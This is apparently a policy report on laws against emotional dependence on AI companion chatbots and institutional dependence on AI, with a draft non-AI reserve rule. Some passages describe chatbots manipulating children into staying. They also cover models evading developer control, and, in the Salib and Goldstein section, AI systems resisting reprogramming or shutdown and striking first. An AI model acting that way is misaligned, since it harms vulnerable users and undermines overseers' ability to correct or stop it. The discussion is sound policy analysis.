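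Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins), and it applies only if someone's life or health has been harmed. The power to shut down a service is a much greater threat to a large company.

### The companions that closed

Around the time the rules took effect, three of China's largest chatbot services, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, announced that they were suspending customised characters. These included virtual romantic partners and recreations of people who had died, according to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review. The rules ban virtual partners only for minors, so the companies went further than required. Perhaps they decided that checking ages and watching for dependence would cost more than the features earned.

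Adults who had done nothing wrong therefore lost companions that may have comforted them. The same article describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who talks to a smart speaker every day because it never loses patience when she repeats a question. Her speaker may not be affected, since it answers questions and does not play a character. But a widow who talked to a recreation of her husband would have lost the recreation after already losing him.

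The rules partly address this objection. Article 6 encourages companies to develop companionship for older people, and Article 20 requires them to warn users before closing a service. Jiang (2026) reports in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that the regulator described its aim as the healthy development of these services, not their abolition.

An earlier case shows that suddenly removing a chatbot feature can hurt users. In February 2023, the maker of the companion app Replika removed erotic role play, shortly after an order from Italy's data protection authority. Many users described something like grief, and moderators of a users' forum posted suicide prevention advice. The company restored the feature for existing users the next month. The reaction was strong evidence of dependence and a reason to end such features gradually.

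It is too early to tell whether the Chinese rules have reduced dependence. The closures show that the rules changed what large companies offer, but former users may have found human company, moved to smaller apps or become lonelier. China's experience with video games is discouraging. In 2019 the government limited how long minors could play, and researchers who examined billions of hours of play found no clear fall in heavy gaming afterwards. Their data did not separate children from adults, so they could have missed a change among children.

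Critics also object that the rules combine protection with censorship. The article that bans inducing dependence also bans chatbots from producing content that harms the nation's honour, contradicts "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the official term for unwelcome accounts of the Communist Party's past. Training data must conform to those values too. Political limits therefore apply even to a user's most private conversations, and software used to detect despair could also be used to detect dissent. Sofi thinks such content rules would probably be unconstitutional in the United States, but the time limits and the protections for emotional data could be separated from them. That seems right, since a two-hour timer doesn't require access to the content of the conversation.

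### Designs "likely to create emotional dependencies"

The European Commission's proposed EU KIDS Act mainly concerns children's access to social media. Mondaq's *The EU's KIDS Act* explains that the proposal also covers AI companions, defined as systems designed for sustained, personalised interaction that simulates or facilitates a social, emotional or interpersonal relationship. The duties for AI companions would also apply to general chatbots that minors can use. The Act was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, according to the law firm Michael Kyprianou & Co.'s *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), and the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text.

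Article 14 would require companies to avoid features and behaviour that simulate interpersonal relationships where these are "likely to create emotional dependencies". A regulator would not need to show that a child had become dependent. Scotland's domestic abuse law is similar in not requiring proof of actual harm, but it does require intent or recklessness, which Article 14 does not.

When the proposal came out, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The text is narrower. It does not prohibit a warm tone, a human-like manner or a feeling of closeness as such, as Zarkos (2026) points out in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*. A chatbot could still comfort a lonely teenager, as long as the way it did so was unlikely to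 make her dependent.

But Zarkos also notes that the proposal does not set a test for what is "likely". Suppose 2% of teenagers who use a companion for a month become dependent on it, compared with 0.5% of those who use a plainer chatbot. The company could argue that dependence is unlikely, since 98% of its teenage users do not become dependent. A regulator could reply that, among a million teenage users, the design is almost certain to make about 15,000 more of them dependent. Both are ordinary uses of the word. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of a safety law better, but it would also condemn a design that harmed one child in 100,000, so someone still has to choose a threshold.

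Companies would have to test a system for risks before releasing it and monitor it afterwards. Dependence may take months to develop, so monitoring matters more than testing. Micro and small enterprises would be exempt. The EU defines these by staff and finances, so a companion app company with 20 employees could be exempt even if it had a great many users.

There is still little evidence that a chatbot's design affects emotional dependence. Zarkos describes an experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang (2026) in which 284 pairs of adolescents and parents compared written chatbot replies in two styles, one relational and one more open about being a machine. Adolescents found the relational style more human, closer and more trustworthy. Those who preferred it tended to have worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety. This suggests that the children most drawn to such a chatbot may be those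 with the least support elsewhere, but the experiment was too short for participants to become dependent.

*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) argues that the proposal has a gap because it does not mention the training that makes chatbots agreeable. The gap may be small, because Article 14 covers the system's behaviour as well as its features. A company would therefore have to correct an over-affectionate chatbot however it became that way.

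Michael Kyprianou & Co. explain that companies would also have to establish that a user is an adult before dropping the protections for minors, which would apply by default. An adult who refused an age check would therefore get the version for minors. National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* gives the maximum fine for AI companions and chatbots as 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or €300 million for a company with a turnover of €5 billion.

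The European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with a parent's consent, in a 2025 resolution summarised in its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. A breach of an age limit is easier to prove than a likely effect, but the limit would also deny comfort to 12-year-olds who would never have become dependent. The Commission's proposal sets no minimum age for companions but gives guardians control over access for under-13s.

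### When a chatbot forgets

Article 14 would also stop chatbots, by default, from using what a minor said in earlier conversations, or any analysis of it. According to Roeingh, the reasons in the proposal's preamble are that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns over time.

Memory makes a chatbot feel like someone who knows the user. If a boy mentions on Monday that nobody sat with him at lunch, and the chatbot asks about lunch on Tuesday, he has a reason to come back on Wednesday. After a year, it would know more about him than any new friend could. A chatbot that starts afresh each day is less like a friend, and he loses less by switching to another chatbot or talking to a classmate. The company also gains less from cultivating him, as in Oberman's model.

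A chatbot that forgets earlier conversations can also miss signs of danger. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday night that she has been thinking about suicide, and on Tuesday asks it to help her write a message offering her favourite things to a friend. A chatbot with no memory of Monday would help, because the request looks generous on its own. Anyone who remembered would recognise it as a warning sign and ask how she was.

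The proposal therefore allows a chatbot to use earlier conversations where this is necessary for the child's safety. But a company often cannot tell which remarks matter until later. To use the exception well, it might have to keep and analyse everything, creating the sensitive record that the rule was meant to prevent. A compromise would be to store only a short safety note, such as "mentioned suicide on Monday", which the chatbot could use to respond more carefully but not to seem closer to the child. The note could still be wrong, and a child who knew about it might stop confiding in the chatbot.

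A determined teenager could also get round a ban on memory by keeping a file of shared memories, as some users in Sharma and colleagues' study did, and pasting it into the chat every evening. A default setting will have more effect on children who are only beginning to get attached.

EU privacy law limits how companies may use personal data, but Zarkos notes that it has a different purpose. A company might process a child's chat history lawfully and securely and still use it to make the child more attached to the chatbot.

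### Reminders in New York and California

New York requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day without showing that anyone was dependent or harmed.

California's law, SB 243, requires reminders every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors, and these must also suggest a break. Operators must tell adults that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Both states require a plan for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide, and from July 2027 operators in California must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. An earlier version of SB 243 would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique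 that slot machines use to keep people playing. Legislators removed that restriction, which came closest to regulating dependence.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a companion chatbot for seven hours without a break on ten days, and never sees the two reminders she should have had each day. If a court counted each missing reminder as a violation, she could claim $20,000. But she would have to show that the missing reminders caused her injury, and the company would argue that she already knew she was talking to a machine.

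Continuous use is also a poor measure of dependence. A teenager who has twelve 20-minute conversations with a chatbot over a day uses it for four hours but may never trigger a two-hour or three-hour reminder, while someone who spends one long evening a month on an interactive story will get several.

In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) compares the two American laws with China's draft. 辛 argues that American law treats users as rational people who should decide for themselves how close to get to a chatbot, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. The US Constitution also helps explain the difference. Sofi notes that a rule requiring a chatbot to stop responding with empathy could be challenged as a restriction on speech. A requirement to state a plain fact is easier to defend.

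In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said it might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using such tools. Other legislatures have continued to legislate, and Legal 500's *Smiling Faces And Safer Online Spaces* (2026) mentions recent legislation in New Jersey.

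### Do reminders help?

Reminding users that a chatbot is not human can help only those who have forgotten or never knew. Most of the attached users in Sharma and colleagues' study presumably knew they were talking to an AI, since they were attached to the AI system itself, and that knowledge had not prevented the attachment.

A reminder that the chatbot is not human could make matters worse for some users. A man with nobody else to talk to might describe the worst day of his life, then see a pop-up telling him that no human has been listening. He already knew that, but the message points out his isolation when he is least able to bear it, and it may push him to leave before the chatbot has suggested where to get help. The Chinese rules increase this risk because they require the reminder when a user shows signs of dependence.

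Their supporters see the reminder as a way to bring users back to other people. 杨 quotes Liu Xiaochun, a law professor in Beijing, who wants systems to remind users when they start to confuse virtual relationships with real ones, and to encourage them to spend more time with other people. The Chinese rules require a different message, which tells users they are talking to a machine but doesn't suggest what a lonely person could do next. A question such as "Is there someone you could call tonight?" would at least offer a suggestion.

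Research on gambling provides some evidence that the wording of reminders matters. In experiments, pop-up messages on gambling machines had moderate effects on how people played, and messages that prompted players to think about their own spending tended to work better than facts about the machine. These results support reminders about time more than reminders about what the chatbot is, but most of the experiments were short, and a gambler is not in a relationship with the machine. Lawmakers adopted both kinds of reminder without good evidence about companion chatbot users. Companies could produce that evidence fairly cheaply by testing different messages at random and asking users a month later how they were.

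### Manipulation under the AI Act

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, note that the EU has no specific legal framework for AI companions. Two general bans in its AI Act could apply to them. One prohibits subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and the other prohibits exploiting people's vulnerability due to their age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

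Besliu (2025), in *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*, argues that the word "purposefully" in the first ban creates a heavy burden of proof, because regulators would need internal documents that companies guard closely. This is a fair criticism, though the ban covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The second ban does not contain the word, so a regulator could use it against a companion chatbot that begged children not to log off, even if nobody at the company had planned this.

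Harm would still be hard to prove. If a 14-year-old talks to a chatbot every night and has stopped seeing friends, her behaviour has probably changed, but a company could say that she was already withdrawing. The second ban also leaves out many of the adults most at risk. It does not list loneliness, and a prosperous, healthy man of 40 whose wife has just left him may not fit any of its categories.

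Regulators can sometimes act without proving anything about dependence. In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million over its legal basis for using personal data, its lack of transparency and its poor age checks. Zarkos rightly cautions that the case does not show that such chatbots cause lasting harm. The authority didn't have to prove such harm, which made the case easier to bring.

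### Where attachment becomes dependence

None of the Chinese, American or EU rules contains a usable test for distinguishing attachment from dependence. A test based on distress or displaced relationships would be too loose for a court, because ordinary attachment can also cause both. People feel distress when a friend moves away, and they usually spend less time with old friends when they start dating someone.

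Age makes the line harder to draw because, as Roeingh notes, the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises China's rules for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable, and proposes also considering users' mental condition. This would protect a depressed 30-year-old, whom the rules now treat like any other adult, but it would also require companies to collect or guess at information about their users' mental health.

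It may be easier to base the line between ordinary use and reliance on the chatbot's behaviour. Roeingh suggests that use becomes reliance when, for example, a chatbot acts upset that a child is leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable or pulls the child away from other people. An inspector could test for all three in an afternoon with an invented user. China already requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it from prolonging the conversation to keep them there. Such rules would not cover a chatbot that was merely kind, patient and always available. Some people would become dependent on that too, though it is hard to say what its maker should have done differently.

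South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization defines "overdependence" as a state in which someone's excessive use of digital services continues and seriously disrupts their daily life. The definition is broad enough to include chatbots, though the law was not written for them. The act requires the government to plan how to prevent and treat overdependence, to support counselling centres and to provide education about it. It does not punish users or require proof that a company caused their condition.

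This is a weak condition rule. The government measures overdependence every year with a questionnaire about smartphones, which has the usual problems of questionnaires. It classed 23.3% of users as at risk in 2020, the year the Act took its present form, and 22.9% in 2024. These figures do not prove that the counselling and education failed, because the share might have risen without them. But the Act does not require the government to keep the share below any maximum, and finding that nearly a quarter of users are at risk does not by itself oblige any company to change its product.

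## Could a law forbid collective dependence on AI?

Existing rules on human control of AI govern individual decisions, the companies that develop AI models, or how capable those models may become. The imagined benefits office could obey all of these rules and still have too few caseworkers to pay its claimants if its AI system disappeared.

### What the rules on human control cover

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is "high-risk" if it helps a public body decide who gets essential benefits. Once the Act's rules for such systems take effect, Article 14 will require providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, for example with a button. The Act will also require the public body to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

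The office could meet these requirements with its 15 remaining caseworkers. Any of them could reject a draft decision or press the stop button, but Article 14 does not require the office to have another way of deciding claims afterwards.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and laws that authorise such decisions with safeguards. Article 22 might apply even if an office has a caseworker confirm each draft. In 2023, in a case about German credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A claimant could argue by analogy that the AI system's draft was the real decision on her claim, since caseworkers confirm 98% of drafts.

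If she won, the office might have to decide her claim again, but she could not make it hire more caseworkers. The office also needs enough staff to honor the right. If 2,000 claimants a month demanded a full human decision, the remaining staff could give one to at most 1,500 of them, even if they did nothing else.

Law about individual decisions can still expose serious wrongs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against people on welfare by automatically averaging their incomes. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would give her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so she would seem to owe money. A Royal Commission found the method unlawful. But the agency could have become just as dependent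 on a system that calculated every debt correctly.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. California's SB 53 also covers models that evade the control of their developer or user, but its definition of catastrophic risk requires that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover some conduct by models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The benefits office's system does none of these things and causes no reportable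 incident, since it does what its developer and user want.

Other proposals would stop companies from building the most capable systems. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 makes a similar demand and adds that people should remain in charge of AI.

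Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, monitor those above 10²², and track the chips needed for them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times the proposed maximum. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* presents the text as a starting point for a world whose leaders already recognise the danger. American policy is some way from that. A section of a US executive order, quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI*, states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of new AI models.

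A ban on more capable systems would limit how much human work AI could take over, and therefore how dependent people could become on it. But the draft treaty deliberately preserves access to current AI, which may already be capable enough for a benefits office to become dependent on it.

### A rule about the condition itself

*The Law of Stop* (2026), on the legal power to halt AI agents, finds that neither AI rules nor existing laws on keeping services running require anyone to be able to deliver a service without AI. It proposes a duty to maintain a defined minimum of service without AI, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or keeping water flowing. The following draft, written for this report as an illustration, applies a similar idea to public bodies. No legislature has proposed it.

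1. No public body may leave an essential function in a state in which the body could not perform it, within a fixed period, without a given AI system.
2. For each essential function, the responsible minister must publish that period and the minimum level of service.
3. A replacement that uses the same underlying model or supplier counts as the same system.
4. Where people's lives or basic income depend on a function, the body must be able to provide the minimum without any AI system.
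5. An independent inspector must test each body every year without warning.
6. A body that fails must publish a plan to recover and carry it out. It may keep using the system in the meantime, and anyone affected may ask a court to enforce the plan.

Suppose the minister requires the benefits office to be able to decide 3,300 claims a month without AI, enough for the claimants with no other income, and gives it one month to switch. The office would fail with its 15 caseworkers, although nobody there had done anything wrong. It would need 33 caseworkers if they could still work at their old speed, or 66 if lack of practice had halved it. Employing 18 more at an assumed wage of 4,000 a month would cost 864,000 a year, about a fifth of what the office saved in wages by adopting AI.

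The length of the period matters as much as the minimum. If the minister allowed a year, the office could pass with its existing staff by promising to train new ones, while claimants waited. A body could also easily satisfy the ban on depending on *a given* system if a second supplier could take over quickly, so the draft separately requires a minimum without any AI where people's basic income is at stake. For less important functions, a body could depend on AI as long as it did not depend on a single system.

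### Objections to the rule

An obvious objection is that the rule is vague. Officials might not know which functions are essential or what counts as performing one. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of involuntary servitude partly because people would not have known what it prohibited. The draft law removes most of this uncertainty by requiring the minister to publish a number and a period for each function. It also includes no prison penalty, so a doubtful case would lead to a dispute about staffing instead of a criminal trial.

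A minister who publishes numbers could, however, set the minimum so low that every office would pass. Parliament could prevent this by writing a floor into the law, such as a requirement to pay everyone without other income on time. The minimum would also have to cover accuracy, or an office could pass by deciding 3,300 claims badly. The law would still have to define an AI system, unless the rule applied to all software, which would make it much broader.

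The rule would require only a minimum service, which addresses the concern that it is too broad. Hospitals cannot run normally without computers, and few people think the law should require them to. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments, but continued to treat emergencies. Restoring the systems took about four months. If hospitals had been unable to treat emergencies, patients would have been in far more danger, whatever kind of software the hospitals had lost.

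People cannot do some tasks by hand, such as calculating the image from an MRI scan. The rule therefore has to protect the function, such as diagnosing a patient, and let the hospital use older software or another kind of scan. It is harder to explain why the law should treat AI differently from other software. One reason is that staff who use a payroll program still practise their own judgement, while staff who use an AI system that drafts decisions may not. There is no good reason to exempt ordinary software that creates equally deep dependence.

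The draft can apply even when no one has done wrong, because it only requires the head of the office to help correct its dependence. Authorities must similarly clean up air pollution they did not cause. She may have inherited the dependence from predecessors who acted sensibly, so it would be unfair to punish her for it. A fine would also make little sense, because it would move public money to another public account and leave the office with less to spend on training. But if she defied a court order to carry out the recovery plan, a court could hold her responsible for defying it.

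Supporters of AI could also argue that voters consented to the system by electing the government that bought it, and that claimants benefit because they get their money sooner. The draft lets claimants keep that benefit. Consent is also a reason for the rule, because future voters should be able to change their minds. A newly elected parliament can usually repeal its predecessor's laws, but it cannot quickly replace caseworkers if its predecessor stopped training them.

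Keeping that choice open costs money that claimants might prefer to receive themselves. Suppose again that there is a 2% chance each year of losing the system for a long time, and that rebuilding the staff takes 12 months. During a long outage, the 18 extra caseworkers could pay 21,600 claimants who have no other income and would otherwise have to wait. The reserve would therefore help an average of 432 people a year, at a cost of 2,000 each. That could be a reasonable price for sparing someone months without an income, but a government with a much more reliable system might reasonably decide that the reserve costs too much. This calculation leaves out that the reserve would also help the office check the system's accuracy and bargain with its supplier.

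Keeping reserves could put a country at a disadvantage to its rivals. This matters less for a benefits office, which has no rivals, than for armed forces, or for private firms if the rule were extended to them. All domestic firms would have to pay for reserve staff, but foreign competitors would not. The rule would at least let everyone use AI at full speed in normal times. For armed forces, being able to fight without a system can be an advantage if an enemy disables it. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, years after dropping it, partly because of fears that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation.

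### Would the state still be able to enforce it?

The most serious objection is that the inspectors and courts enforcing such a law might themselves depend on AI. Kolt calls it "dizzyingly circular" to govern AI through rules that AI systems help to write. He gives the example of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which guides the model's behaviour and lists several Claude models among its contributors. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that people may need AI to review the decisions of other AI systems.

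The draft reduces this problem by relying on a withdrawal test, which people can run themselves. A judge can understand the result without an AI system to explain it. *The Law of Stop* would also require the supervising authority to have its own plan for working without the systems it may order others to stop. That authority should therefore be the first to take the test.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that law cannot control AI at all. Law sorts conduct into legal and illegal, but Veitch thinks autonomous AI increasingly fits neither category, because an AI system is not a legal person and the threat of punishment does not motivate it. He says that applying legal norms to such a system is like reading a criminal statute to a horse. He thinks even authoritarian states would fail to control AI, since they cannot imprison software or make it loyal.

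The comparison works less well against a rule like the one above, because the draft rule binds the office that uses the AI system, just as laws about horses bind their owners. Veitch's examples of AI beyond the law's reach include agents that operate on blockchains and control their own money. The law can reach a benefits office's supplier, which has an address, a contract and a bank account.

Veitch's other arguments do not depend on whether the AI system can be punished. He points out that law often protects arbitrary power, as English law did until the 1990s by allowing a husband to rape his wife. He considers the reply that this law changed and that the law on AI could change too, but he thinks the second change would mean giving up property, individual legal personality and other foundations of a capitalist economy. That may be true of a law that tried to end the power of technology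 companies, but a law could require the employment of 18 more caseworkers without giving up any of these.

Veitch is more persuasive when he predicts that AI suppliers will become too big to fail. If public services could not survive a supplier's collapse, the government would have to rescue the supplier at the public's expense, as governments rescued banks in 2008. Veitch expects that people will by then be less able to respond, because they will depend on the technology. This is a reason to keep reserves while officials still know how to use them. The rule needs people to enforce it, and no wording could make up for legislators, inspectors and judges all losing the ability to work without AI.

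### Alternatives to the rule

A legislature could instead reserve certain functions for people. For example, a law could allow only a caseworker who had read the file to refuse a claim. If the office refused a tenth of its 10,000 monthly claims, it would need ten caseworkers for this work. In Emerson's terms, a reserve kept for emergencies makes people less dependent on the AI system. Reserved functions do this too, but they also keep the institution dependent on people, who can object or refuse to cooperate in their daily work. Reserved functions therefore protect better against gradual disempowerment than an emergency plan that nobody uses.

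They also have greater drawbacks in ordinary times. If people made more mistakes than the system, requiring human decisions would harm claimants. Caseworkers might also sign refusals that AI had written, and the law would then protect only the appearance of human judgement. Ten people refusing claims would also be too few to keep payments going if the system failed.

Mandatory drills would be cheaper. A law could require every office to work without AI for a few days a year and publish the results, without setting a minimum standard. This would reveal dependence but not oblige anyone to reduce it. *The Law of Stop* adds two safeguards for AI agents that act directly on the world. Equipment under an agent's control should have a marked manual stop that anyone present can use without a password, and the law should limit the irreversible actions an agent can take before a stop takes effect.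 For example, a system that pays benefits could hold unusual payments for a day. These measures would make an emergency easier to contain, but an office would still need people to do the work afterwards.

A society-wide limit would deal with failures that affect many institutions at once. Suppose each of ten benefits offices would need 18 extra caseworkers if its AI system failed, or 180 in total. If no more than two offices could lose their systems at the same time, all ten could share a travelling reserve of 36. To make that assumption reasonable, the government could bar more than two offices from using the same model. Offices could pay into the reserve in proportion to the staff they had cut, so that none could save money by leaving preparation to the others.

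This would cost a fifth as much as ten separate reserves, but it would be risky if the different models failed together. Kolt warns that apparently separate AI agents can share underlying models and behave in highly correlated ways. Suppliers may also use the same data centres. The government would therefore have to track what each system relied on, and keep a larger reserve if it could not show that the systems were independent. A limit on AI's share of *all* work could not replace these measures, because that share is a poor measure of dependence.

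Taxes are another way to spread the burden. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a percentage of what an AI provider charges for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The revenue would go to the country where the customer is, even if that country has no AI companies. The companies that rent out computing power would check the number of tokens. If they could not, the government would charge a standard rate for that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues accept that the first two methods still need technical research, and that companies running models on their own hardware could escape the tax.

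The proposal would mainly raise revenue and do little to reduce institutional dependence. It would exempt businesses that use AI to provide something else, including those that had replaced their staff with it. Even if it covered the benefits office, it would hardly change the office's decision. If a system costing 1 million a year replaced 4 million in wages, the tax would have to reach 300% before the system cost as much as the staff. A tax also reduces use most among people with good alternatives, who are the least dependent. A 10% tax would cost the office 100,000 a year, far less than the 864,000 needed for its reserve. A government could still use revenue from many AI users to help pay for reserves where they mattered most.

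### Should AI systems own property?

These measures assume that people or human organisations own AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues list restrictions on AI systems owning assets as a possible remedy, because wealth would give these systems influence that no longer came from people. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that very capable AI systems with their own goals should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for harm done to them. Their argument is based on human safety and does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

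The argument starts from current law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If the system's goals differed from the company's, the company would want to reprogram it or switch it off. The system would expect this and try to prevent it, which would give people more reason to act quickly. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do best to attack first whatever the other did, although both would prefer peace to conflict.

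Salib and Goldstein think that a simple right not to be switched off would fail, because an AI system could not trust people to respect that right as the system grew more powerful. They expect contracts to work better because each small deal would benefit both sides. People might, for instance, provide computing power in return for a new medicine. If such deals continued, their total value could exceed what either side could gain by attacking. Property rights would let AI systems keep what they earned, and the right to sue would protect those earnings. But Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems any right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities broadly private, because such rights could suddenly change the balance of power.

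One of Salib and Goldstein's examples shows that peace can benefit both sides but might do little to protect human influence. Suppose a war between people and AI systems would destroy 20 of the world's 100 units of resources, and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40 units from fighting, so both would prefer to split the 100 equally. If the AI systems became 90% likely to win, they could expect 72 units from a war and people could expect 8. A deal that gave people 9 units and AI systems 91 would still be better for both than fighting, but people would have lost most of their influence. Salib and Goldstein also concede that the rights they propose would do little good if AI systems eventually had nothing to gain from trading with people.

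The dispute is therefore partly about which danger matters more. Salib and Goldstein mainly want to prevent a violent conflict, while Kulveit and colleagues fear a peaceful loss of human influence. Giving AI systems property rights could reduce the danger of conflict but make that loss more likely. Kolt similarly warns that AI rights "could backfire" because AI systems might use their legal status to shape laws in their own interests, as corporations did.

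As a compromise, Arbel and colleagues propose "A-corps", companies that AI systems would run and people would own. Each would have a digital certificate, and a public register could show what an AI agent was allowed to do, such as spend up to $10,000. Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require registration for AI agents that deal with the public. They reject Veitch's view that punishing AI is pointless. They expect an AI system to avoid fines, whether or not it can feel anything, because it needs money and computing power to achieve its goals.

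They also respond to the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They argue that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the revenue, and voters could ban AI from critical sectors or allow only A-corps with good records to grow. This is a fair reply to someone who worries only about inequality, but it is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that votes would remain effective once the state no longer needed people's work.

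Human owners might also keep only formal authority. An owner could legally take an A-corp's money and close it, but she might not dare to if a hospital or her own income depended on it. A ban on AI property would have the same weakness. The draft rule would still help in either case, because the owner would be free to close the A-corp if the hospital could function without it.

Governments can try A-corps on a small scale, with limited assets and in sectors that people could run without them. Full property rights for AI systems would be much harder to withdraw, because a legislature would have to confiscate wealth from systems that its economy might by then depend on and that would have strong reasons to resist.
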